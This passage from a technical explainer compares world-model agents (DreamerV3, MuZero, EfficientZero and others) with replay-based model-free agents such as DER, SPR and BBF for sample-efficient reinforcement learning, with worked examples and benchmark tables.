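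More computation seems to reduce the number of real steps DreamerV3 needs. Hafner and colleagues trained versions with between 12 million and 400 million parameters on two other tasks. The larger versions scored higher and needed less interaction, and more updates per real step also helped.

### How errors compound

In a rollout, the world model's prediction becomes its next input, so a mistake at one step affects every later step. Suppose that a model gets each step right with a fixed probability and never recovers from an error. The chance that the whole rollout is correct is then that probability multiplied by itself once per step:

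| Chance of a correct step | 15 steps | 50 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98.5% | 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 86% | 61% | 0.004% |
| 95% | 46% | 8% | practically 0 |

A model that predicts each step correctly 99% of the time is accurate enough for DreamerV3's short rollouts but not for simulating a long game. Real models can be less accurate over many steps than that rate suggests, because a wrong prediction gives the network an input unlike its training data, which is likely to make the next prediction worse. Suppose a model misplaces a ball by one pixel at each step and also enlarges any existing error by 10%. After 15 steps the ball is 32 pixels off, compared with 15 if existing errors didn't grow. After 50 steps the error is over 1,100 pixels, on a screen 160 pixels wide.

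To limit this error, researchers usually keep rollouts short and start each one from a real state, which resets the error to zero. Kaiser and colleagues found that rollouts of 25 and 50 steps worked about equally well, and rollouts of 100 steps slightly worse. In the game Seaquest, rollouts of 1,000 steps that did not start from random real states did much worse. SimPLe also trains its model partly on the model's own predictions in place of real frames, so that it learns to continue from slightly wrong frames.

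Short rollouts omit rewards that come after the rollout ends. Both agents estimate these rewards with a learned value function, the critic, which can also be wrong. A longer rollout relies more on the world model and less on the critic, so the best length depends on which of them is more accurate.

An imperfect rollout can still be useful, because errors matter only when they change which action is best. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models*, found that a strong earlier world model predicted the next state exactly only 47% of the time in Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional survival game on a grid. At that rate, the probability of five exact predictions in a row is about 2%, yet the agent trained in this model learned to play well. Many of the errors are harmless. Creatures in the game move at random, so a model that predicts a step to the left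 when the creature went right has still produced a possible future, and the policy can learn from it. SimPLe's model sometimes split the ball in Pong in two, which also did little harm.

### From recurrent states to tokens and diffusion

Later agents mostly kept the loop and changed the model. IRIS, from 2022, uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, as its world model. A separate network first converts each frame into tokens, which are entries in a learned codebook of visual patterns. The transformer then predicts the next frame's tokens from earlier tokens and actions, much as a language model predicts words. It can use earlier frames directly, while a recurrent model has to compress them into a single memory state.

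A codebook has a limited number of entries, so small details can get lost. DIAMOND, from 2024, works with images instead of tokens. Its world model is a diffusion model, which generates each frame by starting from random noise and gradually removing it, guided by the recent frames and actions. This preserves details such as a distant enemy or a small ball, but each frame takes several passes through the network.

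Simulus went back to tokens. *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) presents it as a combination of four components, most of which concern how the agent trains rather than how it generates frames. The modular tokeniser handles images and other kinds of input. The agent gets an extra reward for exploring, which addresses the problem DreamerV3 had in Freeway. The world model trains more often on some stored experience than on the rest. The networks predict rewards and returns by choosing among numbered ranges, as DreamerV3's do, which works better for very large and very small values.

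Kim and colleagues addressed an error in token models that makes objects multiply or vanish during a rollout. Suppose a creature is equally likely to move one tile left or right. A model that fills in all the tiles at once gives each of the two tiles a 50% chance of containing the creature and then draws them separately, so it produces two creatures a quarter of the time and none a quarter of the time.

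Identifiable Token Correspondence (ITC) changes only the last stage of prediction. For each position in the next frame, it either copies a token from the previous frame or generates a new one. It scores each copy by the probability the transformer assigns to that token in the new position, limits how far a token may move, and penalizes new tokens. A solver then finds a good assignment for the whole frame, using each old token at most once, so a single creature can no longer be copied into two tiles. On Craftax-classic, ITC lengthened training from 46.3 to 48.2 hours.

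For Atari 100k, Kim and colleagues added ITC to Simulus and compared the result with earlier agents. A higher IQM is better, and so is a lower optimality gap:

| Agent | World model | IQM | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Recurrent | 0.487 | 0.510 |
| STORM | Transformer | 0.561 | 0.472 |
| DIAMOND | Diffusion | 0.641 | 0.480 |
| Simulus | Transformer with tokens | 0.990 | 0.412 |
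| ITC | Simulus with copied tokens | 1.092 | 0.376 |

DIAMOND has a higher interquartile mean (IQM) than STORM but a slightly worse optimality gap, so it probably gained little in the games where agents do badly. The largest improvement is from DIAMOND to Simulus. Better exploration and training are the more likely causes, since Simulus went back to using tokens and more detailed images therefore cannot explain the gain.

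The improvement from Simulus to ITC is less certain, because the comparison uses five runs per game and gives no intervals. Results on Craftax-classic also suggest that copying tokens contributes only a little. Kim and colleagues gave the earlier model a better way of representing positions in space and time, which raised its return from 68.6% to 71.9% of the maximum. Adding the copying step then raised it to 72.5%. This last gain of 0.6 points is smaller than its uncertainty, which is about 0.8 points based on the errors they report, although they describe the gain as significant.

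ITC's return on Craftax-classic is above the 65% that human experts achieved. Return counts every achievement equally, but the game has a second measure that gives more weight to unlocking many different achievements. The experts scored 50.5% on that measure, and ITC scored 35.6%. After a million steps of practice, the agent was still worse than people at rare achievements.

"State of the art" has a narrow meaning in this line of work. *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* claims it only among world-model agents that do not plan. The Atari comparison by Kim and colleagues includes only agents of that kind, so it leaves out BBF, EfficientZero and EfficientZero V2. BBF, a model-free agent, had passed an IQM of 1 in 2023, a level that the best world-model agents without planning had reached only recently.

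### Rare rewards and recorded play

A Dreamer agent may still need a lot of real practice when rewards are rare, as they are in Minecraft. To get a diamond, a player must first collect or make a series of other items, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes. Hafner and colleagues gave DreamerV3 a reward for each of 12 milestones along the way and let it play for 100 million steps. At 20 steps a second, this is 58 days of play, though they report about 100. All ten trained agents found at least one diamond, which no earlier agent had done from scratch without human data or a staged sequence of easier tasks. Even at the end of training, they found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

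Its successor, Dreamer 4, learns from recorded play without practising in the game itself. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap fitted a world model to the recordings and trained the agent inside that model. They report that Dreamer 4 is the first agent to obtain diamonds purely from recordings.

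## Searching ahead in a learned model

MuZero uses its model to choose each move, unlike SimPLe and DreamerV3. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presents it as a successor to AlphaZero, which mastered Go, chess and shogi by search but needed the rules of each game. MuZero matched AlphaZero in all three games without being given the rules, and also learned 57 Atari games.

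### MuZero's model

The model has three parts, all neural networks:

- Representation, s₀ = h(o₁, …, oₜ), turns the observations so far into a latent state.
- Dynamics, rₖ, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ), takes a latent state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state.
- Prediction, pₖ, vₖ = f(sₖ), gives the policy pₖ (a probability for each action) and the value vₖ (the return the agent can expect from that state).

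The agent computes s₀ from real screens and can then follow any sequence of actions by applying g repeatedly, without generating a screen. MuZero receives a list of legal moves only for the real position on the board. Deeper in a search it could consider an illegal move or play on after checkmate, but illegal moves never occur in the games it learns from, so the policy network soon gives them very low probabilities.

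### One decision by tree search

MuZero chooses a move by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures by adding one state per simulation. In each simulation, the agent starts at the current state, follows the most promising actions until it reaches one it has not tried in the tree, and uses the model to predict the result. It then adds up the predicted rewards on the path and the value of the new state, and passes this return back to every action on the path.

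At each state in the tree, the agent follows the action with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average return of the simulations that took action a, and P(a) is the probability that the policy network gives to a. N is the number of earlier simulations that chose an action at this state, and n(a) is the number that chose a. The second term favours actions that the policy network gives a high probability and the search has rarely tried. In searches as short as MuZero's on Atari, c stays very close to 1.25.

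Suppose the agent can go left or right, and its policy network gives left 60% and right 40%. To keep the arithmetic short, all returns lie between 0 and 1, future rewards count in full, and an untried action has a Q of 0. (MuZero rescales Q to this range using the lowest and highest values in the tree.) Five simulations might go as follows:

| Simulation | Score of left | Score of right | Action followed | Return | New average for that action |
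|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Left | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.50 | Left | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.71 | Right | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 1.03 | Right | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1.03 | Right | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The scores tie at first, and in this example the agent breaks the tie by choosing the more likely action, left. In simulation 2 it goes left again, looks one step further and predicts a worse outcome. The score for left falls, so the agent tries right for the first time. In simulation 4 it looks one step beyond right and predicts a reward of 0.5 and a state worth 0.3, for a return of 0.8.

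The search ends with two visits to left and three to right, so right gets a probability of 60%, although the policy network gave left the higher probability. During training, MuZero draws its move from these proportions, which keeps some variety in its experience. Later in training, it gives more weight to the most visited moves. In the last quarter of an Atari run, it first raises each count to the fourth power, which would give right a probability of 81 / (16 + 81), or 84%. A real search is longer, with 50 simulations per move in Atari and 800 in the board games.

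### How the search trains the networks

The agent stores the search's proportions with the transition as the training target for the policy network. In the example, the policy loss is −(0.4 ln p(left) + 0.6 ln p(right)), which is smallest when the network gives left 40% and right 60%. The next time the agent meets a similar state, its search starts from better probabilities and can use its simulations on better moves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a loop in which search improves the training targets and training improves later searches.

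For each stored state, MuZero runs its model forward through the next five actions that the agent really took, and adds up three errors at every step:

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error)

The reward target is the real reward. In Atari, the value target is the discounted sum of the next ten real rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows them. The loss does not compare a predicted latent state with the real screen or with the latent state computed from it. The latent state can therefore omit scenery and represent only what affects rewards, values and good moves, whereas DreamerV3 is trained to reconstruct the whole screen.

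This worked very well with a huge amount of play. MuZero had a median human-normalised score of 20.4 over the 57 games after 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of play.

### Reanalyze

A stored policy target goes out of date because it came from a search with older, weaker networks. MuZero Reanalyze, a version that Schrittwieser and colleagues designed for smaller budgets, searches again from stored states with the latest networks. The new result replaces the stored policy target in 80% of updates, which requires more computation but no new experience. Q-learning with a replay buffer does something similar when it recomputes a target from its current action values, but Reanalyze repeats a whole search.

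With 200 million frames per game, MuZero Reanalyze reached a median of 7.3, compared with 4.3 for LASER, the best model-free agent in the comparison at about that number of frames. That is 500 times as many frames as Atari 100k allows. Ye and colleagues' own implementation of MuZero Reanalyze, run for two hours per game, scored a mean of 0.562 and a median of 0.227, both lower than the scores of SPR, which never searches.

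Ye and colleagues blame the training signal. Rewards are scarce, the value targets are noisy because they depend on the agent's own estimates, and the policy targets come from a search in the same model the agent is still learning. If the agent has not yet found any reward, a model that predicts zero reward and zero value everywhere makes no error on either. Every action in the search then has the same Q-value, so the visit counts roughly follow the policy network's existing probabilities, and the network learns almost nothing from the policy target. The model could fit all three targets without representing where anything is on the screen.

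### EfficientZero: a denser signal for the model

EfficientZero keeps MuZero's search and Reanalyze, and makes three main changes. The most important one is a self-predictive loss. After a real step the agent has two versions of the next latent state. The dynamics network predicted ŝₜ₊₁ from the previous state and the action, and the representation network computed sₜ₊₁ from the new screen. Training pulls the prediction towards the state computed from the screen:

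consistency loss = −cos( sg(P₁(sₜ₊₁)), P₂(P₁(ŝₜ₊₁)) )

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so the loss is −1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. P₁ and P₂ are small extra networks, and sg again marks the side that training holds fixed. Using P₂ on one side and sg on the other comes from SimSiam, a method for learning from unlabelled images, where it helps keep the network from giving every image the same latent state. EfficientZero applies the loss up to five steps ahead. The loss gives feedback on all 6 × 6 × 64 = 2,304 numbers in the latent state. SPR trains with a nearly identical loss.

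Ye and colleagues tested the effect of the consistency loss by freezing trained networks and fitting a decoder to reconstruct the screen from a latent state. The decoder could reconstruct the current screen whether or not the model had been trained with the loss, but it could reconstruct the basic features of predicted screens only if the model had been. The predictions of the model trained without the loss may still have contained this information, because MuZero doesn't require predicted and observed states to have the same form. But its policy and value networks then have to process both forms, which is harder to learn from little data.

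### Predicting a total instead of each reward

When the ball in Pong is about to pass the paddle, it is easy to predict that the player will lose a point but hard to predict at exactly which step. MuZero predicts a reward for each step, so if its latent state is slightly blurred, it may count the lost point twice or miss it.

The search needs only the total, because it computes Q as

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏvₖ

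EfficientZero therefore directly predicts the sum of the reward terms, which Ye and colleagues call the value prefix. A recurrent network takes the predicted latent states in order and updates the running total after each one. On a fixed set of Pong data, a network that predicted separate rewards fitted its training data better than one that predicted the value prefix, but its predictions five steps ahead were much worse on new data. It had probably memorised the timing of individual rewards.

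### Correcting stale value targets

Suppose that early in training the agent stored a sequence in which it drove into another car two steps after a given state. The agent has since learned to avoid the crash, but a value target computed from the five rewards stored after that state still includes the penalty for it. The target makes the state look worse than it is under the agent's current policy.

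EfficientZero uses fewer real rewards from older sequences:

zₜ = uₜ + γuₜ₊₁ + … + γˡ⁻¹uₜ₊ₗ₋₁ + γˡν

The u terms are stored rewards, and ν is the value from a new search at the state where those rewards stop. For fresh data, l is 5, and it falls by one for every 30,000 training updates since the agent collected the sequence, to a minimum of 1. In the driving game Up N Down, this method reduced the average error of value targets for early sequences from 0.657 to 0.569.

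In a test on eight games, using fewer rewards from old sequences mattered more than using the value from the new search. In Qbert, the full agent scored 15,269. It scored 7,945 without the reward adjustment and 14,738 without the search value. A model-free agent could make the same adjustment, so much of this improvement may not need a model.

### What each change contributes

Ye and colleagues removed the changes one at a time and trained the agent on all 26 games:

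| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| Without stale-target correction | 1.475 | 0.836 |
| Without value prefix | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| Without consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 0.562 | 0.227 |

The paper also reports a second mean and median for the full agent, 1.904 and 1.160, which later papers often cite as 190% and 116%. The table uses the figures from the abstract (194.3% and 109.0%), which match those calculated from the paper's game-by-game scores.

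Removing the consistency loss hurts performance by far the most, lowering the score in 21 of the 26 games. The drops in mean score from removing each of the three changes separately add up to 1.99, more than EfficientZero's lead of 1.38 over MuZero, so the changes must partly depend on each other. For instance, a more accurate model makes the search values in the corrected targets more reliable.

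The exact sizes of the drops are uncertain. Without the consistency loss, the agent scored 237 in Breakout in this experiment but 12 in the experiment with eight games. Using the lower score would reduce its mean over 26 games by 0.30 and make the consistency loss look even more important. Because one game can change a mean this much, the means in the table are too uncertain to rank the other two changes.

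These gains take a lot of computation. EfficientZero makes 120,000 updates, each on 256 stored sequences, and it searches again for 99% of the policy targets, with 50 simulations per search. Even counting only one search per sequence, that is about 1.5 billion predicted steps, or 15,000 for each real step. DreamerV3 trains on about 1,920 predicted steps for each real one.

### EfficientZero V2

Wang and colleagues reduced the computation each search needs and used search for more of the training. On Atari, V2 needs only 16 simulations per search. With so few, visit counts are a poor guide to which action is best, because the agent may never try a good action if the policy network gives it too low a probability. V2 instead uses Gumbel search, which starts by drawing a set of different candidate actions, eight on Atari. It adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each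 action's probability and takes the actions with the highest totals. This usually selects likely actions but sometimes includes unlikely ones.

The agent then eliminates candidates in rounds. For example, it could simulate all eight once, the best four once more, and the best two twice more, which uses 8 + 4 + 4 = 16 simulations. If the estimated values are right, the best candidate is on average at least as good as an action drawn from the policy, but this is not guaranteed when the model has errors. Because the search needs only a sample of actions, it can also control robot joints, which have too many possible movements to list.

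V2 also computes value targets from the search by averaging the returns of all simulations. In the five-simulation example, the target is (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 5 = 0.5. This target contains no stored rewards, so an outdated policy cannot distort it, but it depends entirely on the model and the value network.

Wang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error of this average that shrinks as the number of simulations grows. The derivation seems to treat the errors of different simulations as tending to cancel out. But if the value network overrates every state by the same amount, averaging 16 simulations does not reduce the error, while the formula gives a squared error about a quarter of the true one.

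V2 therefore does not trust the model at first. For the first 40,000 training steps, and afterwards for the newest 20,000 transitions in the buffer, it uses targets based on real rewards. It uses search values only for older data once the model has had time to improve. Wang and colleagues tested this mixed target in three Atari games:

| Value target | Asterix | Up N Down | Qbert |
|---|---|---|---|
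| Mixed | 61,810 | 15,224 | 16,058 |
| Real rewards over several steps | 26,023 | 13,726 | 9,463 |
| Generalised advantage estimation | 22,817 | 16,255 | 7,807 |

(Generalised advantage estimation blends targets of different lengths.) The mixed target is far ahead in two games and slightly behind in the third. V2 beats the human reference in all three, so they provide little evidence about games it plays badly. V2 scored 0 in Freeway, as DreamerV3 did, probably for the same reason.

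### Does the gain come from search in play or in training?

Search enters MuZero's learning and play in three places. It provides policy targets, it chooses the moves that generate experience during practice, and it chooses moves in the final test. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated these uses on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, two Atari games and three simulated control tasks. They scored each version so that an untrained policy is 0% and full MuZero is 100%, and report medians:

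| Policy targets | Moves during practice | Moves in the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step look-ahead | Policy network | Policy network | 46.7% |
| Full search | Policy network | Policy network | 68.5% |
| One-step look-ahead | Full search | Policy network | 66.7% |
| Full search | Full search | Policy network | 90.3% |
| Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

The agent keeps about 90% of its performance when tested without search, and most of the benefit of search comes during training. Search gives the agent better targets to learn from, and using it to choose practice moves helps about as much, because better moves lead to more useful experience.

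Go and Acrobot (swinging up and balancing a two-part pendulum) are exceptions in which search at test time was important. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found the same contrast between Go and Atari. MuZero played Atari well using only its policy network, and it didn't improve further with more than about 100 simulations per move. In Go, it kept improving with searches up to 100 times as long as those used in training.

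Hamrick and colleagues measured these effects after a large amount of training, and left MuZero Reanalyze to future work. An agent with two hours of practice may depend more on search in play, because its policy network has had less time to learn from the search results. Neither Ye and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested this on Atari by switching off search in play while keeping it in training. MuZero and EfficientZero both search with 50 simulations per move, yet EfficientZero's mean score is more than three times as high. Search alone is therefore not enough with little data, but a better model improves both the training targets and the moves in play, so the comparison doesn't show how much each improvement contributes to the score.

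Searches don't need to be deep to help. Hamrick and colleagues found that looking only two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Longer searches during testing sometimes lowered scores. With 625 simulations per move, agents scored a median of 4.7 percentage points below their usual level, possibly because the model's errors added up.

A perfect model did not help much either. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real simulator, the typical gain was about two points. When they made the search explore every action equally, without guidance from the policy network, performance collapsed, even with the simulator. The agent rarely takes actions that its policy rates as bad, so its value network gets little training on the states they lead to, and the search then chooses actions that the value network overestimates.

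If looking ahead can replace practice, it should help most in situations the agent has not practised. To test this, Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simple Pac-Man game and then put them in new ones. Searching with the learned model raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which they fell sharply. Searching with the real simulator raised scores more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but they levelled off far below those of an agent trained directly on the new mazes. Even with the simulator's correct predictions, the agent still had to judge the resulting positions using values learned in the old mazes.

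## Reusing stored experience without a model

In the ten-state corridor, an agent learned as much by replaying one walk as it could have learned from a model of that walk. Van Hasselt and colleagues argue that replay can also match a learned model on much harder problems. They tested this by giving a model-free agent two hours of Atari play, the same amount SimPLe had.

### When replay matches a model

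Suppose an agent picks a past state and the action it took there from its replay buffer. To update its action values, it can use either the stored reward and next state or a world model's prediction of them. Both options give the same update if the model perfectly reproduces what the agent has observed, but if the model makes mistakes, some of its updates will be worse. A model used only in this way takes extra computation and should not reduce the number of real steps the agent needs.

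The argument covers only states the agent has visited and actions it has tried in them. Van Hasselt and colleagues expect models to be more useful for other states and actions. With a model, an agent can search ahead from its current state even if it has never been in that exact state. A buffer is little use for this, since at best it contains the one sequence of events that followed the agent's last visit. Model errors also do less harm in a search, because the agent doesn't learn from the predictions as though they were experience. If the model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, the agent tries it, hits a wall, and stores a real transition that helps to correct the model.

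A model can also predict the results of actions the agent has not tried, such as stepping left in the corridor. Or the agent can run a model backwards. It starts from a real state, predicts which earlier state and action might have led there, and updates the earlier state's value. This is as good as predicting forwards if the model is perfect, and van Hasselt and colleagues expect it to be safer if the model is poor. A wrong forward prediction damages the value of a real state, while a wrong backward prediction may only change the value of a state the agent will never meet.

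The argument applies only partly to SimPLe. Its rollouts start from stored states but continue for 50 steps with actions chosen by the current policy, so they soon reach states that are not in the buffer. Training on these states could help the agent if the model generalises well, or hurt it if the model's errors are too large. Only an experiment could show which effect is stronger.

### Replay against models in small mazes

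Van Hasselt and colleagues first compared Q-learning with replay to Dyna-Q with a neural network as its model, in a maze where the agent could see only the 5 × 5 squares around it. Both agents completed 25 episodes in fewer real steps when they made more updates per step, and the improvement was similar for both.

They then compared replay with forward and backward models in the four-room maze, using tables instead of networks. Each model initially treated all outcomes as equally likely and adjusted the probabilities as the agent observed transitions. Such a model is mostly wrong at first. With 100 possible next squares, for example, one observation raises the probability of the correct square from 1% to only about 2%.

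The agent learned faster with the backward model than with the forward one, but neither did better than replay when the maze was fully predictable. The forward model matched replay only after 2,000 episodes, while the backward model matched it early on and then did slightly worse. When the maze moved the agent to a random neighbouring square 20% of the time, the agent with the forward model never learned the best policy. Van Hasselt and colleagues suspect this happened because their model sampled the reward and the next state separately, so the two could be inconsistent.

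These results support backward models, but not necessarily the reason given for using them. In a table, the model can predict only real squares as earlier squares, so a wrong backward prediction also damages the value of a real square.

### Why generated data can make learning unstable

Training on generated data can fail even when the model is correct. Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrate this with two states whose estimated values are w and 2w, where w is the only number the agent can adjust. The discount factor is 0.99 and all rewards are 0, so the correct value of w is 0.

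Suppose w is 1 and the agent updates state 1 from a transition to state 2. The target is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, which is above the current estimate of 1, so the agent raises w. This also raises the value of state 2, and therefore the next target. Updates from state 2 push w back down. Suppose also that either state is equally likely to come next. If the agent updates both states equally often, w falls to 0, the correct value. But if more than about 68% of the updates are to state 1, w grows without limit.

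An agent that replays whole episodes evenly avoids this problem, because nearly every state that appears as a next state also gets its own updates. A model, however, can generate next states that the agent rarely or never updates. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that replaying transitions evenly is stable when values depend linearly on the state's features, and that the same method can diverge when it uses a model. The proof does not extend to neural networks, or to agents such as Rainbow that replay some transitions more often than others, so it does not guarantee that replay will work on Atari.

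### Rainbow with SimPLe's budget

Van Hasselt and colleagues retuned Rainbow for 100,000 steps, which produced the agent DER (data-efficient Rainbow):

| Setting | Standard Rainbow | DER |
|---|---|---|
| Real steps per update | 4 | 1 |
| Real rewards in each value target | 3 | 20 |
| Real steps before updates begin | 20,000 | 1,600 |

They describe these as the only changes, but their list of settings also gives DER a smaller network and a higher learning rate.

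DER matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 real steps and was about 25% ahead after 100,000. It replayed 3.2 million transitions in total, while SimPLe generated 15.2 million steps. Reading a transition from memory also takes much less computation than generating a video frame.

The evidence that DER learned more from the same amount of play is weaker than the evidence that it learned with less computation. Its listed scores are higher than SimPLe's in 16 of the 26 games (17 according to the paper's text). However, SimPLe has the higher mean on those scores, 0.36 against 0.29, mainly because it did much better at Krull, Crazy Climber, Boxing and Pong. Van Hasselt and colleagues ran DER only five times per game. Over 100 runs per game, its mean was 0.35 and its median 0.19, so it was roughly level with SimPLe on the mean and ahead on the median.

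Frequent updates were important to the improvement. DER did much worse when it updated only every fourth step, and it was still significantly worse when each update used four times as many transitions to keep the total amount of replay the same. Longer targets also helped. Targets with 10 or 20 real rewards worked about equally well, while targets with 5 gave much lower scores, though still comparable to SimPLe's.

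### Why too many updates make an agent worse

Making more updates per step helps an agent only up to a point, after which it gets worse. *AltNet* (2025) shows this for SAC (soft actor-critic), a model-free agent for continuous movements, in a task where a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop. SAC improved as the replay ratio (the number of updates per step) rose to 8, but was worse at 32.

One cause is overfitting to early experience. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues call this the primacy bias in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They let SAC collect 100 transitions with a simulated four-legged robot, then updated the agent 100,000 times on those transitions before normal training began. After almost a million further steps, the agent had still not recovered.

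Ordinary replay also gives early transitions more influence. An agent that replays evenly from everything it has stored can draw its first transitions throughout training, but its last ones only briefly. For an agent that takes 100,000 steps and draws 32 transitions per update, the expected number of times it uses a transition is:

| Transition collected at step | Replay ratio 1 | Replay ratio 8 |
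|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 147 | 1,179 |
| 50,000 | 22 | 177 |
| 99,000 | 0.3 | 2.6 |

The early data also comes from the agent's worst play. If the network overfits to it, the agent keeps playing badly and collects more poor data.

Poor data is only part of the explanation. Nikishin and colleagues trained SAC with nine updates per step, which made it fail on the four-legged robot. They then gave all the data it had collected to a new agent with a randomly initialised network, and this agent quickly approached the best possible performance. The failed agent's buffer had contained enough information, but its network could no longer learn from it. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) explain that networks gradually lose their ability to learn and generalise as they train, so an agent with too high a replay ratio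 loses this ability before it has collected enough data.

Overestimated values are another cause. The Q-learning target uses the highest estimate among the available actions, which is often the one with the largest upward error. If three actions are all worth 0 and the network estimates them at −1, 0 and 1, the target uses 1. The agent normally corrects such an error after it tries the overrated action and receives less than the estimate. With many updates between real steps, the error can spread to other states before the agent tries that action.

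Sometimes the estimates never return to normal. Nikishin and colleagues observed an agent whose value estimates grew far too large and stayed that way for hundreds of thousands of steps, even though it used double Q-learning, a standard method for reducing overestimation. In a pole swing-up task with rare rewards, the estimates collapsed instead. The agent had found the reward in about 2% of its stored episodes, but its network learned nothing useful from them.

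### Shifted images and self-prediction

DrQ shifts the images by a small random amount each time the agent replays a transition, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual screens. A shifted screen should have nearly the same value as the original, so the network has to learn value estimates that hold for all the shifted versions. This needs no extra prediction task or additional data. In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020), adding the shifts to a version of DQN significantly raised its median score on Atari 100k, to above DER's.

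The benefit may have little to do with recognising shifted images. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) describes a test of a later version of DrQ on a simulated running robot. The camera moved with the robot, so the agent did not need to cope with shifts. The agent still could not make consistent progress without shifted images, but its performance improved slightly when the researchers switched the shifts off after 500,000 steps. In this task, the shifts seem to have helped mainly by keeping early learning stable. Atari agents with two hours of practice are in that early stage the whole time.

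SPR (self-predictive representations) adds a self-predictive loss, which covers up to five future steps, to a modified version of DER. The overall loss is

total loss = Q-learning loss + 2 × self-predictive loss

SPR never uses its predictions to generate practice or choose moves. Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, tested SPR with two updates per step. Without shifted images, it did about as well as DrQ, and adding them raised its median to 0.415, 55% higher than the previous best. This suggests prediction and image shifting help in partly different ways. The researchers also checked that SPR's other changes, such as the extra updates, were not responsible for the improvement.

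### Resetting the network and keeping the buffer

Neither method restores a network that has already lost its ability to learn. Nikishin and colleagues address this by regularly replacing some or all of the network's weights with new random ones while keeping the replay buffer. They reset only the last of SPR's five layers, every 20,000 steps, but could reset the entire network in SAC, which received a short list of measurements instead of images.

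The agent's performance dropped after each reset, but in the robot tasks it usually recovered within a few thousand steps, because the agent could train its new weights on everything in the buffer. Emptying the buffer as well made performance much worse. Nikishin and colleagues suggest thinking of the buffer as a kind of model, since the agent forgets its behaviour but keeps its record of how the environment works.

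With 20 runs per game and the best settings for each version, resets raised SPR's IQM on Atari 100k from 0.380 to 0.478, and the 95% intervals were well apart. Resets also raised SAC's IQM on robot control tasks from 501 to 656, but with ten runs per task the intervals overlapped. The results also fit the explanation that resets work by undoing overfitting. Resets improved SPR by over 40% at four updates per step and more than doubled SAC's performance at 32 updates per step. L2 regularisation and dropout, two common methods of reducing overfitting, did not have the same effect.

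Resets also help when value targets span more steps, because these targets are noisier and easier to overfit. Resets improved SPR's performance by up to 40% with 20-step targets but did not improve it with 3-step targets.

D'Oro and colleagues used resets to make many more updates. Their agent, SR-SPR, resets at a fixed interval of updates, so a higher replay ratio means more resets for the same amount of play. Each reset fully resets the last layers and moves the weights of the earlier convolutional layers that process the image 20% of the way towards random values. SR-SPR can use a replay ratio of 16 without losing performance. Its IQM over 30 runs per game was 0.631, compared with 0.337 for the original SPR over 100 runs.

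### How BBF uses a larger network

BBF starts from SR-SPR and uses a much larger network. Schwarzer and colleagues found that, with no other changes, SR-SPR did best with a network at its normal width or twice as wide, and collapsed at greater widths, so they also changed the training.

BBF uses a 15-layer residual network, in which shortcut connections carry information past some of the layers, instead of the three-layer network that Atari agents had used since DQN. Each layer is four times as wide as in the standard version, for a total of about 39 million weights. At each width setting, the three-layer network performs worse than the residual network despite having about 50% more weights, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement.

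BBF has a replay ratio of eight, meaning it makes eight updates per real step. Each update uses 32 stored sequences, so BBF replays about 25.6 million sequences over two hours of play, eight times DER's 3.2 million.

**Harder resets.** Every 40,000 updates, BBF moves its convolutional weights halfway to random values:

new weight = 0.5 × old weight + 0.5 × random weight

SR-SPR keeps 80% of the old weight. At a replay ratio of 8, BBF resets every 5,000 real steps, which is less than six minutes of play.

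**Update horizon.** The update horizon is the number of real rewards, n, in each value target:

target = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ max Q(sₙ, a)

Here sₙ is the state after the n rewards, and the maximum is over the actions available there. In the corridor, a target with n = 10 would carry the final reward back to state 1 in a single update, while n = 3 would take four rounds. However, as in EfficientZero, a longer target includes more rewards from outdated policies. BBF therefore starts with n = 10 after each reset, so that the new weights learn quickly, and lowers it to 3 over the next 10,000 updates, so that they learn more accurately later.

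Multi-step targets had already proved useful with replay, even though they do not correct for differences between the current policy and the older ones that collected the data. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus et al., 2020) found that they were the only technique tested that helped much in learning from a larger replay buffer.

Over the same 10,000 updates, the discount factor γ rises from 0.97 to 0.997. The delay at which a reward counts half as much as an immediate one therefore grows from about 1.5 to 15 seconds of play. The agent first learns the value of near-term rewards, which are easier to predict, and then that of later ones.

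With weight decay, each update also pulls the weights slightly towards zero, which discourages the network from using large weights to fit accidental details of the stored data.

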